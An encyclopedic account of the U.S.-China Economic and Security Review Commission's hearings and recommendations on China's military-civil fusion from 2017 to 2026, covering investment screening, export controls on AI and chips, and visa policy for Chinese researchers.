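# The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on military-civil fusion, 2017–2026

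## The Commission, military-civil fusion and the first reports, 2017–2018

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission, or USCC) is a bipartisan body that advises the United States Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. Congress created it in October 2000, around the time lawmakers were debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to its *Hearings Archives*, the Commission's mandate is to investigate the "national security implications" of trade and economic relations between the two countries and to report every year with recommendations.

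From 2017 on, the Commission's work repeatedly addressed military-civil fusion (MCF), the Chinese state's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. If the policy works as intended, an ordinary sale, investment or research partnership with a Chinese company may strengthen the PLA. The Commission cannot stop these dealings itself, but it makes recommendations, and Congress and the executive branch decide whether to adopt them.

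### How the Commission works

The Commission has 12 members, according to Georgetown Law's *Professor from Practice Jennifer Hillman Testifies on Addressing Chinese Market Distortions* (2018). Party leaders in the House and Senate choose them, and many are former lawmakers, officials and officers, as Fox Business reported in *Congress urged to bar US acquisitions by China state firms*. Among current members, for example, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer chose Mike Kuiken, who worked in Congress for two decades, and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson chose Leland Miller, who co-founded a firm that gathers data on the Chinese economy.

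Kuiken described the Commission's yearly routine in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The Commission usually holds six hearings, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report of about 800 pages. Witnesses submit written testimony, speak for a few minutes and take questions. Staff add their own research from open sources, and Miller said staff often tell commissioners when the evidence does not support a claim.

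After a hearing in March 2017, the chairman and vice chairman of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress in April. In the letter, printed in the Commission's hearing record, *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017), they listed the witnesses, pointed to the testimony and promised a fuller treatment in the November report. The recommendations in that report open with phrases such as "Congress consider" or "Congress direct". They are not binding, and Congress does not have to respond to them.

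### What military-civil fusion means in practice

In the technology chapter of its 2017 annual report, *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*, the Commission noted that China's 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020) reaffirmed a long-held commitment to let technology, staff, capital and information move between the economic and defence sectors. The chapter called this "integration", but by June 2019 the Commission had used "military-civil fusion" in the title of a hearing.

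To make the armed forces and the civilian economy work together more closely, the Chinese Communist Party set up a new body in January 2017, the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development. Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of the Party, leads the commission, which first met that June. This raised the policy's status and put Xi in direct charge of a task that had required ministries, companies and the armed forces to cooperate.

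Supercomputers are the most concrete example in the 2017 chapter. The Chinese company Inspur built the Tianhe system with Intel's commercial processors, and China's national supercomputing centres ran machines of this kind. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology then used two of them, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, to simulate nuclear explosions. This required no stolen designs or chip sales to a weapons laboratory, because civilian and military users had access to the same machines.

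The Commerce Department responded on 18 February 2015 by requiring licences for supercomputer components going to the university and to the national centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to the Commission, the requirement kept China from upgrading Tianhe-2 and would cause trouble for at least 154 other Chinese supercomputers with Intel parts. But by 2017 the world's fastest computer was another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, whose processors were all designed and made in China. The question of how long a denied component stays hard to replace recurs throughout the Commission's later writing on chips.

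### The policy tools

The 2015 measure was an export control, a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Many controls concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system. BIS can restrict a product wherever it goes, or it can restrict particular customers. It restricts customers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. The Tianhe rule restricted customers, naming four institutions.

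The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments with nine Cabinet members, screens inbound foreign investment for risks to national security. The president can block a deal if there is credible evidence of a threat and other laws are not enough to address it, and no court can review that decision. Presidents had blocked only five transactions before the 2018 reform, four of them with Chinese buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform* (2019).

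Under outbound investment screening, the government reviews or prohibits American investment in sensitive sectors abroad. It matters because an investor can bring expertise and contacts along with money. The United States had no general outbound screening system in 2017 and 2018, and did not adopt one until the 2020s.

Research security covers the measures that stop universities and laboratories from passing sensitive knowledge to a foreign state. Such knowledge can be transferred without a shipment that needs a licence or the purchase of a company. The Commission's main examples were two Chinese recruitment schemes. Project 111, launched in 2006, aimed to hire 1,000 foreign experts from the world's leading universities and institutes. The Thousand Talents Program, launched in 2008, had brought more than 4,000 foreigners to Chinese laboratories, companies and research centres. China also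 paid some experts to divide their time between a post abroad and one in China.

### The 2017 hearing and report

The Commission's hearing of 16 March 2017, "China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech: Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology", had nine witnesses on three panels. Commissioners Katherine Tobin and Daniel Slane presided. Tobin stressed how fast China was closing the gap, and Slane said that Chinese dominance was "not a foregone conclusion".

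Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing consultancy Intersect360 Research, told the hearing that the U.S. lead in high-performance computing was under pressure. The United States still had the strongest suppliers and nearly half of worldwide spending, but the most powerful machine had been in China for four years. Snell wrote in his testimony that the United States was "simultaneously losing the ability to rein in other countries via export control". Steady Chinese state funding for home-grown machines was part of the reason.

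John Costello, an analyst at the security firm Flashpoint, made a similar point about quantum technology and largely blamed unsteady federal funding and poor coordination between U.S. agencies. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the University of California, San Diego, called the technological lead "our opportunity to lose". Edward You of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) described the transfer of genetic data. He said that medical progress depends on large and varied sets of this data, and that Chinese sequencing companies were gaining lawful access to American data through partnerships and accreditation, while Chinese rules largely prevented foreign access to China's own data.

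These witnesses described an American problem at least as much as a Chinese one, and the two recommendations in the technology chapter reflected this view. The Commission asked Congress to order a strategic plan for American science and technology, updated every two years. It also asked that the FBI and the Commerce Department warn academics, investors and start-ups about Chinese recruitment schemes, investors and espionage. The second request was an early research-security measure, but a mild one because it relied on information and imposed no duty on any university.

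The hearing had no panel on artificial intelligence (AI), but the chapter's boldest finding was that China, led by the search company Baidu, was "now on par with the United States" in the field. The Commission attributed this to state support, research institutes in the United States, recruitment and investment. Chinese firms had invested in at least 51 American AI companies between 2010 and 2016. One was Neurala, whose technology the US Air Force and NASA had used. In July 2017 the Chinese government had published a plan to match the international level in AI by 2020 and be at the forefront by 2030.

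The chapter's evidence was weaker than its headline claim. The United States still led in AI patent applications, companies and funding. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had worked for Microsoft and Google, said that the most advanced research still took place in the United States and that Chinese researchers dominated the middle level. The chapter's example of a Chinese lead was a Baidu system for synthetic speech. Its summary table used the label "close competition", which fits this evidence better than parity.

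On military-civil fusion, the Commission wrote that technology American firms shared with Chinese partners "could be transferred to China's military". This was a claim about risk, and the chapter traced American technology through a Chinese company to a PLA user only in the Tianhe case. The Commission had good reason to say the risk was growing, since commercial companies were making more of the breakthroughs in AI, robotics and biotechnology than armed forces were. The analyst Elsa Kania, whom the Commission cited, concluded that this made the spread of dual-use AI hard to control. A government can guard a weapons laboratory much more easily than a whole industry that publishes, hires and raises money across borders.

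### The 2018 hearing and report

A year later the emphasis had moved to trade. The hearing of 8 June 2018, "U.S. Tools to Address Chinese Market Distortions", took place during a dispute over American tariffs. On the first panel, the economist Chad Bown, Linda Dempsey of the National Association of Manufacturers, Celeste Drake of the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the trade lawyer Jennifer Hillman discussed subsidies, price distortions and limits on investment. On the other panel, Lee Branstetter, Mark Cohen, Willy Shih and Graham Webster discussed technology transfer and intellectual property theft.

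In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S. Tools to Address Chinese Market Distortions* (2018), co-chair Glenn Hubbard explained why technology belonged in a trade hearing. Hubbard said that China needed innovation to raise wages and productivity, and that while this in theory meant research and education, it had often included theft, cyber espionage and requests that foreign companies hand over technology. The other co-chair, Jonathan Stivers, warned that existing WTO agreements often could not address such practices and that doing nothing was also risky. In written testimony (2018), Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, noted that the Commission had already heard much about how to make China stop, and instead discussed steps the United States could take by itself.

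The 2018 annual report continued this approach. Its section *Tools to Address U.S.-China Economic Challenges* listed forced technology transfer with subsidies, tariffs, ownership limits and data rules as parts of one industrial policy that favours Chinese firms. This treats the harm as an American company's loss of know-how to a competitor. Military-civil fusion can harm American security even when the company sells its technology willingly and at a good profit, so a trade settlement that satisfied the company would not reduce the PLA's access. The Commission first brought technology, trade and fusion together in a single hearing in 2019.

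### From a recommendation to two laws

The first of the Commission's 26 recommendations in 2017 concerned CFIUS, and it is a good test of what the Commission can achieve. The Commission marked ten of the 26 as especially significant and pressed in particular for a stronger CFIUS, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *China Commission Recommends Action to Address Security Concerns from Chinese Investments* (2017). The 2017 report's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* contains the full text.

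Nine months later, on 13 August 2018, President Trump signed a defence act that contained the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The Senate had passed the package by 87 votes to 10 and the House by 359 to 54, according to Freshfields' *CFIUS and Export Control Reforms Have Arrived* (2018). The table compares the Commission's main requests with the Congressional Research Service's summary of FIRRMA.

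| The Commission's request, 2017 | FIRRMA, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Ban purchases of US assets by Chinese state-owned or state-controlled buyers | No ban; a filing duty for certain deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest |
| Review every deal that gives another Chinese buyer control | Mandatory filing in certain cases only |
| Review new Chinese-controlled plants and sites | Review of certain property deals near military and other sensitive government sites |
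| Widen "control" to cover venture capital, joint ventures and licences | Review of non-controlling investments in critical technology, critical infrastructure and sensitive personal data |
| Ban Chinese investments that give control over critical technology or infrastructure | Case-by-case review |
| Add a test of net economic benefit | No such test; national security remains the standard |

The largest change concerned non-controlling investments. Under the old law, a Chinese fund could buy a small stake in an American start-up, gain access to its technology and avoid CFIUS review as long as it did not control the company. FIRRMA closed much of that gap. The Treasury Department soon tested the new powers in a pilot programme that required investors to declare certain deals in critical technology, including some that gave them no control, according to the Congressional Research Service's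 *Deadlines, Programs, and Regulations Mandated by FIRRMA* (2019). Congress also lengthened the first stage of review from 30 to 45 days and authorised $20 million a year for the committee's work.

Congress was more cautious than the Commission in its treatment of China. FIRRMA calls for fuller reports on foreign investment, particularly Chinese deals. It also lets CFIUS treat investors differently by country of origin, without naming any country. A nonbinding "sense of Congress" provision suggests that CFIUS consider whether a deal involves a "country of special concern" that seeks critical technology.

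An earlier version of the bill would have let CFIUS review joint ventures in which an American technology company contributes intellectual property to a foreign partner. Technology companies objected, and Congress dropped the provision, according to the law firm Mintz (2018). Another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2018), judged the final law "somewhat less sweeping" than the 2017 bill.

ECRA covered part of that area. It gave the Commerce Department's export controls a permanent statutory basis, as Akin Gump explained in *The CFIUS Reform Legislation—FIRRMA—Will Become Law on August 13, 2018* (2018). It also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. Once the government lists a technology, an American company may need a licence to share it with a Chinese partner, and CFIUS can examine foreign investments in firms that make it. If the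 Commerce Department is slow to list a technology, that export control is missing and CFIUS can review fewer investments.

The timing makes it hard to say how much the Commission influenced FIRRMA. A senator introduced the bill on 8 November 2017, the same month as the Commission's report, so the drafting must have begun earlier (Bill Sponsor, *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*, 2017). The Senate Banking Committee had already held a hearing on CFIUS that September, one day after the government rejected a Chinese-backed bid for the chip company Lattice Semiconductor. Senators wanted to know whether CFIUS had "sufficient authority" (U.S. Congress, 2018).

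The Commission had already proposed mandatory review of Chinese state-owned buyers, an economic benefit test and coverage of new plants in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018). No statute followed for six years, so the Commission's advice alone was not enough. But those drafting legislation in 2017 could draw on its ideas well before that year's report.

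Another source of proposals was a draft report that Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh wrote in February 2017 for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that buys new commercial technology. They estimated that Chinese investors took part in a tenth of American venture capital deals, and they urged that CFIUS cover venture investments and joint ventures and that investors in critical technologies report to it. Both the Commission and the Pentagon draft had called for wider coverage and compulsory filing, which became law at least in part. Only the Commission had called for a ban on state-owned buyers and an economic benefit test, and both proposals failed.

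None of the Commission's 26 recommendations in 2017 called for export control reform, and its 2018 report appeared after ECRA had passed. In the ChinaTalk interview, Kuiken named FIRRMA among the big China measures that came out of Congress and said that many such ideas had begun either with the Commission or with members of Congress. That description is fair, but it leaves open who first proposed FIRRMA. The record supports the modest claim that the Commission kept a set of proposals in circulation for years and Congress took up the ones that also had other backers.

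## The 2019 hearings and the chapter on AI and military-civil fusion

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019) listed eight hearings for that year, and at least three dealt with military-civil fusion or the technology strategy behind it. The April hearing covered space, the 7 June hearing covered artificial intelligence, new materials and new energy, and the 20 June hearing covered the PLA's global ambitions. The June hearings mattered most for the Commission's later work on AI, because witnesses disagreed about how far ahead China was and commissioners disagreed about what the problem was.

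### Two accounts of the problem

Commissioner Thea Lee and Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland co-chaired the 7 June hearing. Lee (2019), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Thea Lee*, described an industrial competition with military consequences. She said all three sectors were young, so new products could create some jobs and destroy others. These products could also give a weaker military ways around an opponent's superior conventional weapons.

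Lee put part of the blame on the United States. Chinese companies had jump-started their energy storage production by buying American battery manufacturers, and within two years China dominated the battery supply chain. It planned to triple its lithium-ion battery production capacity. China also had more nuclear reactors under construction than any other country, and its companies were paying for new reactor designs while the American industry declined. In materials science, China was ready to commercialise discoveries from American laboratories that US taxpayers had helped to fund. Lee attributed this to "the absence of supportive policy in the United States" and American companies' willingness to outsource key stages of production.

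Cleveland (2019), in *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland*, was more concerned with the links between the two countries. Cleveland said military-civil fusion was a key component of each of China's major industrial plans and had three aims: to reduce dependence on foreign technology, to prepare the economy to mobilise rapidly in support of the military, and to build strong capabilities in cyber and information warfare. American universities and companies might become "unwitting partners", because China's military could freely use the results of supposedly civilian research.

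These accounts lead to different policies. Lee's account supports providing research money, factories and customers at home, and export controls do little for an industry that has already moved abroad. Cleveland's account supports closer checks on who works with whom.

Cleveland's warning also depends on American knowledge reaching a Chinese civilian partner, the partner passing it on, and the PLA being able to use it. China's published plans are good evidence that the government wants this to happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

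### Three witnesses on AI

The first panel of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) was to examine China's limitations as well as its ambitions, and to weigh commercial interests and scientific openness against national security. Cleveland introduced Jeffrey Ding as an Oxford doctoral student whose weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI had more than 4,000 subscribers.

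Ding told the Commission that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. The United States still led in the quality of its research and in the technologies that AI products depend on, such as chips. This directly challenged the Commission's 2017 finding that the two countries were on a par. A Chinese company could sell an excellent face-recognition system and still need American processors and programming tools to build it. Counting companies or products would miss this dependence. Because of it, the United States could restrict the supply of both, which gave China a reason to develop substitutes.

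Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treated AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has uses in most industries. The same image-recognition method can sort medical scans or pick out vehicles in satellite photographs, so a rule that covers the method will affect hospitals as well as armies.

Toner also discussed talent and data, two common measures of national strength in AI. Quantity alone is a poor guide to either. A large store of mobile-payment records can help a company detect fraud, but it will not help a navy recognise submarines. Researchers can move between countries, and Toner regarded the ability to attract and keep foreign specialists as an American advantage. This complicates any policy that treats Chinese students mainly as a route for technology to leave the country.

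Elsa Kania, of CSET and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focused on the PLA. Chinese military thinkers expected a shift to warfare they called "intelligentised", in which AI would become as important as information networks already were. The PLA was interested in drone swarms, systems that help commanders make decisions, and software that finds targets. Kania also saw obstacles, since an army needs suitable data and technically trained people before it can make much use of a commercial breakthrough, and the PLA had not fought a major war in decades.

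Ding and Kania can both be right about Chinese AI, although they seem to give opposite impressions of it. A country could trail in AI research and still put useful military systems into service, because a drone does not need the world's most advanced model. A country with strong technology companies could also gain little military benefit from them if its army is slow to buy their products or lacks the staff to run them. China's position relative to the United States in AI was therefore a poor guide to whether military-civil fusion worked.

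### Materials, energy and space

The other two panels in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) reflected Lee's concerns. Richard Silberglitt of the RAND Corporation and representatives of the American composites and graphene industries spoke on new materials. Joanna Lewis of Georgetown, Jessica Lovering of the Breakthrough Institute and James Greenberger of the battery trade association NAATBatt covered renewable energy, nuclear power and energy storage. These sectors are also dual-use. Carbon-fibre composites, for example, go into both missiles and wind turbines. But where China already led, as in batteries, the United States had little to withhold, and its dependence on Chinese supplies was the larger problem.

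At the April hearing on space, the analyst Lorand Laskai testified about a case in which technology moved in the other direction. China's private rocket companies multiplied after the government opened the sector to private capital in 2014, and they drew on engineers and technology from the state groups that build the country's missiles and launch vehicles. American investors in these companies face a different risk from the one Cleveland described, because the start-ups have connections to the defence industry from the beginning, and an ordinary ownership check may not reveal them.

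On 20 June, Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation, gave the executive branch's view. *Technology and Power in China's Geopolitical Ambitions* (Ford 2019) presented technology as a means by which Beijing sought national power. The testimony is useful evidence of how the State Department understood China's strategic intentions, but China could still fail to carry them out in research or procurement.

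### The 2019 chapter and its recommendations

In November, the Commission brought this material together in Chapter 3, Section 2 of its annual report, "Emerging Technologies and Military-Civil Fusion". It found that China was pursuing leadership in all three sectors through a strategy that involved the whole of society. Fusion was meant to serve economic growth as well as defence. One of its mechanisms was government-backed venture capital, which lets the state direct money to young companies with military potential without taking over their research.

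The Commission's central finding about American partners was that fusion's breadth and opacity raised the chances of academic and business partnerships aiding the PLA. This is easier to defend than a claim that most partnerships do so. It is also hard to disprove, because a lack of visible military links can itself be taken as a sign of opacity.

Several recommendations followed. The Commission asked Congress to:

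- have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, study China's efforts to co-opt students and researchers at American universities, and test how well visa screening deals with them;
- create a higher education advisory board under the FBI, with regular meetings between university presidents and federal agencies;
- order a National Science Foundation study of China's influence on technical standards;
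- set up an early-warning system for threats to the supply of critical materials;
- extend the research tax credit to the first stages of putting new products into production.

The first two proposals addressed Cleveland's complaint about unwitting partners, and the last two addressed Lee's complaint about weak support for American industry. On universities, the Commission went further than the general warnings it had requested in 2017 by proposing a standing board where the FBI and university presidents could regularly discuss particular cases. None of the five proposals would have blocked a sale or a research partnership.

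These proposals matched the AI testimony less closely. Ding's assessment gave Congress a reason to protect the American lead in the foundations of AI, but the proposals did not single out chips. Toner had stressed the value of foreign talent, while the request to the Government Accountability Office concerned the danger some of those people might pose. An audit could have served both purposes if it had separated the few risky cases from the many harmless ones.

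### How well fusion works

Cleveland had mentioned Xi's leadership of the fusion effort as part of a growing threat. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* offers another reading of his role. China formally launched fusion as a national strategy in 2015 and applied it to logistics, personnel and mobilisation as well as weapons research. Governments seldom need their top leader to coordinate something that already happens by itself, so the creation of a central commission less than two years after the launch may show that the leadership thought the strategy needed a stronger push.

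Kania and Laskai developed this criticism in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), for the Center for a New American Security. They argued that American officials often mistook China's aims for achievements, and they rejected the idea that every Chinese company was already an arm of the military. Private companies still had trouble entering a defence market dominated by large state groups. Kania and Laskai saw fusion as a real policy with uneven results, and thought American officials needed to know which companies took part.

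Procurement records are better evidence than speeches and plans because they show who the PLA chose to pay. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and sorted the winners by type.

State-owned defence companies and research institutes with defence ties were still the leading suppliers. But most of the organisations that won more than one contract were companies that reported no state ownership, which CSET called nontraditional vendors, and many of them were young. These contracts are strong evidence that the PLA can buy AI from outside its old supply base, and they count against the view that fusion exists mainly on paper.

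The evidence for Cleveland's full warning is weaker. A contract notice identifies the seller but does not show whether the product works or whether any part of it came from an American university, investor or chip company. The PLA also keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices. Because the records begin in 2023, they cannot show how much had changed since the Commission wrote its chapter, or whether fusion policy caused the change.

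The CSET results therefore support the Commission on the last link, from Chinese civilian companies to the PLA, but do not settle the first link. BIS can find companies that win PLA contracts publicly and consider them for the Entity List. It cannot use that approach to reach suppliers whose military work is secret, and those suppliers are the best argument for rules that cover a whole technology.

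## Restricting trade, investment and research, 2020–2023

In 2019 the Commission asked mainly for studies, meetings and early warnings. From 2020 to 2023 it also asked for restrictions. It proposed that officials refuse some visas because of ties to military-civil fusion, that the government screen American investment abroad, and that Congress reconsider how the United States licenses exports.

### Students and researchers

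In October 2020 the Commission published *Overseas Chinese Students and Scholars in China's Drive for Innovation* (Lloyd-Damnjanovic and Bowe, 2020), a staff report on Chinese graduate students and researchers in American science and engineering. It described a system that reaches people at different stages of their careers. Government scholarships pay for study abroad and require recipients to return and work in China for two years. Recruitment schemes and subsidies for new companies bring back people who have stayed abroad longer. Professional associations and start-up contests gather know-how from those who settle permanently in the United States.

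Some links to the PLA were direct. One China Scholarship Council programme took doctoral applications through the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA institution that had simulated nuclear explosions on the Tianhe computers. The council also had an online jobs board where China's main nuclear weapons complex advertised in 2017.

About 89 per cent of Chinese students abroad paid their own way, according to a 2018 report by China's education ministry, so most owed the state no service in return for funding. In January 2020 the United States had about 370,000 Chinese students, of whom about 130,000 were studying science or engineering at graduate level or above. The staff report described those who took part in the transfer system only as "a minority of undetermined size".

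Since 1985 American policy has left fundamental research, the kind scientists normally publish, open to foreign students, so a student could learn a technique in an American laboratory and later use it at a Chinese defence institute without breaking American law. Prosecutors therefore relied largely on secondary charges such as visa fraud. Officials refused fewer than 5 per cent of the visa applications they had flagged as a technology transfer risk, because they were short of analysts and suspicion was not always a legal ground for refusal.

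In its December 2020 recommendations, the Commission asked Congress to let officials deny a temporary visa to anyone associated with a strategic competitor's technology transfer programmes. Membership of a recruitment scheme would count, as would a scholarship that dictates the field of study or requires government work afterwards. Officials could also consider undisclosed work for a foreign military, or ties to a university or department that the US government had designated as part of military-civil fusion.

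In May 2020, the Trump administration had already suspended visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, though according to the staff report it was unclear which institutions this covered. The Commission's proposal would have put a similar test into immigration law. Consular officers can apply such a test quickly, but it may exclude graduates of designated universities who have never done military work and admit graduates of other universities who later join weapons laboratories.

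A visa rule also cannot restrict scientists who are American citizens. Puglisi (2023) told the Commission in February 2023 about a 2017 plan for a national technology transfer system, under which China sought "high-level overseas talent", including foreign scientists with no Chinese ancestry.

The main objection to such measures is that the United States would lose skilled people. The staff report quoted Philip Hanlon, the president of Dartmouth College, who wrote with Matthew Slaughter in 2018 that foreign-born students kept out of the United States would still innovate, but elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* supports their argument, reporting that between 2000 and 2017 at least 80 per cent of new Chinese PhD graduates in the main science and engineering fields intended to stay in the United States. In biotechnology, the China Data Lab's *Chinese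 Talent, American Enterprise* found that even among the most mobile inventors, most patents benefited American enterprises.

The Commission itself supplied evidence for this objection. *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a section of its annual report, listed a shortage of engineers among the obstacles to China's military AI. It cited a 2019 study of 2,800 elite Chinese AI engineers by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that about three-quarters lived outside China and that 85 per cent of those had gone to the United States. A broad ban on Chinese students could therefore ease the PLA's shortage of engineers. For similar reasons, Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, called exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm", but accepted tighter controls in sensitive dual-use fields.

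Despite these figures, some people who stay may still pass on what they learn. The staff report had described organisations that work with this group, but did not estimate how much those organisations obtain. The harm from broad restrictions is thus much better documented than the benefit, which favours the staff report's narrower recommendation to welcome the students and cut their ties to particular state programmes.

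### American investment in Chinese companies

On 19 March 2021, the Commission held a hearing on American investment in China's financial markets and military-industrial complex. Co-chair Bob Borochoff noted in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Bob Borochoff* (2021) that American investment in these markets was at record levels just as Washington was restricting purchases of shares in Chinese defence groups. The other co-chair, Jeffrey Fiedler, pointed to China's efforts to draw more foreign capital into its listed companies.

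According to the hearing's agenda, the first panel examined the state's role in Chinese markets. One witness, Tamar Groswald Ozery of Harvard Law School, explained that the Communist Party can influence companies it does not own through internal party committees, which oversee appointments and management decisions, organise political education and monitor employees. American investors who check only the list of shareholders will miss this influence.

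Zachary Arnold, who studied investment in AI and advanced chips at CSET, advised restraint. According to CSET, he wanted any limits to be multilateral and to focus on "the few transactions" likely to pose serious security risks. If the United States acts alone, a Chinese start-up may be able to raise the same money elsewhere.

Two cases in the Commission's 2023 report show how hard it can be to pick out those transactions. Goldman Sachs invested in 4Paradigm, one of China's largest AI companies, in 2020, months after 4Paradigm had won contracts to design software for the PLA, so there was a military contract for a screening office to find. The bank later helped sponsor 4Paradigm's share offering in Hong Kong, and withdrew in April 2023, a month after BIS put the company on the Entity List. Sequoia Capital China was an early investor in the other company, Eversec, and the PLA contract that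 the Commission cited dates from November 2021. An office that screens investments in young companies may find no military contract because the company has not yet won one.

### Outbound screening, from proposal to law

The Commission's 2021 annual report called for a review of outbound investment. The stated purpose was to secure critical parts of the supply chain, according to Fortnam (2021) in *U.S.-China Commission*. The government might therefore review a plan to move production of an essential good to China even if the PLA had no use for that good. Amanda Lee of the South China Morning Post reported that the recommendation was one of 32 and that the Commission said it did not mean to stop American companies from operating or investing in China.

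By August 2022 both Congress and the White House were pushing for a law requiring companies to notify the government of such investments in advance, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Ramps Up Scrutiny of Foreign Investments* (2022). Supporters argued that export controls often miss the expertise and contacts that come with American money. Critics replied that companies could route money through a third country and that Beijing could withhold information about the Chinese company. They also expected lawsuits; the phone maker Xiaomi had won a court order in March 2021 against an earlier American ban on buying its shares. Ben Joseloff, a former lead counsel for CFIUS, thought it would be less disruptive to revive proposals that Congress had cut from the 2018 investment law.

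Congress had still not passed a law when President Biden issued an executive order on 9 August 2023. Using emergency powers, he directed the Treasury Department to ban the most dangerous investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and to require notification of others. The order did not cover the offshoring of supply chains, the Commission's original concern. The consultancy Rhodium Group noted that American investors had already begun to avoid Chinese chip and quantum companies, while biotechnology start-ups, which the order left out, had been a key focus for these investors for five years. The order may therefore have stopped less investment than its list of sectors suggests.

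The Treasury first proposed banning investment in AI software designed "exclusively" for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, although it considered changing the word to "primarily". Under military-civil fusion, a company can sell the same image-recognition system to a factory and an army, so the word "exclusively" would have left such a system outside the ban.

The Treasury's final rule, issued in October 2024 and effective from 2 January 2025, added a ban on investment in developing any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whatever the system's purpose. In December 2025 Congress wrote outbound screening into statute in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the covered sectors and gives the Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations. The Commission's idea took four years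 to become law, and in that time its main purpose changed from protecting supply chains to slowing China's progress in a few technologies.

### The April 2023 hearing

At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* on 13 April 2023, ten witnesses testified on the subject and its implications for export controls and investment screening. Chairman Carolyn Bartholomew said that American controls appeared to have slowed parts of the PLA's modernisation. China still struggled to make high-performance engines for fighter aircraft and propulsion systems for submarines. Bartholomew was more worried about commercial technology with military uses, especially AI. Unlike a fighter engine, a computer chip has many possible buyers and no obvious purpose.

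Elsa Kania, who had testified on the PLA and AI in 2019, wrote in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) that the Chinese state could force private companies to hand over technology, but relied mainly on incentives to get them to take part in fusion. The PLA had opened a procurement website in 2015 so that new suppliers could see what it wanted. In 2017 it set up a unit in Shenzhen, apparently modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to buy commercial technology quickly. Local governments started investment funds, and the armed forces held contests for drones and image-recognition software. The PLA reportedly used the RoboMaster S1, a small ground robot from the drone maker DJI, in training for urban warfare.

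Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of the country's private high-technology companies worked on defence projects in 2019, mostly in support roles. Kania thought the share had probably risen since, and warned that a few suppliers could matter a great deal.

The estimate shows why export controls are hard to target. A rule that treats every Chinese technology company as a military supplier will restrict many that are not, while a list of known suppliers will be out of date as soon as another company wins a contract. Kania favoured a targeted approach that would limit the damage to research and business, as well as immigration policies that attract talent and more money for American science.

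Cordell Hull, who had been acting head of BIS in 2019 and 2020, called fusion one of the hardest problems in export control. In April 2020 BIS had tightened its rules so that exporters needed a licence to send a range of goods to military users in China, which BIS would refuse by default. In December it published a list of 102 military users, 57 of them Chinese. The list was incomplete, and exporters still had to investigate customers not on it.

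Hull also described export controls as "a time-limited solution", because rivals find substitutes and ways around the rules. Like Kania, Hull wanted cooperation with allies and did not want controls to hold back American innovation. But Hull said that in a close case "national security must always win". That principle matters under fusion because uncertainty about buyers' military connections makes many cases close.

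### From a civilian buyer to a military user

Suppose a Chinese software company orders American processors for a hospital project. The exporter checks whether the processors need a licence for China and whether the buyer is on a restricted list. If neither is true and the exporter has no reason to suspect a military use, the sale can go ahead without a government decision. However, of the 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA that CSET identified, only 22 were on American export control and sanctions lists in 2021, according to the Commission's 2023 report.

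The exporter must also look for warning signs, but the evidence is often in China. The Chinese government has censored references to military-civil fusion since 2018 and restricted foreign access to company registers. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of an American firm that investigates business partners.

If the sale needs a licence, BIS has to decide based on what it knows at the time. The hospital project may be real. BIS sometimes approves sales even to companies on the Entity List. Between November 2020 and April 2021, for example, it granted 113 licences involving the telecommunications company Huawei, worth up to $61 billion.

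Once the goods arrive, American officials can ask to see how the buyer uses them, but they seldom do. BIS issued 41,446 licences in the 2021 fiscal year and carried out end-use checks on 1,030, or about one in forty. These checks also need the Chinese government's cooperation and cannot show what will happen to the processors a year later.

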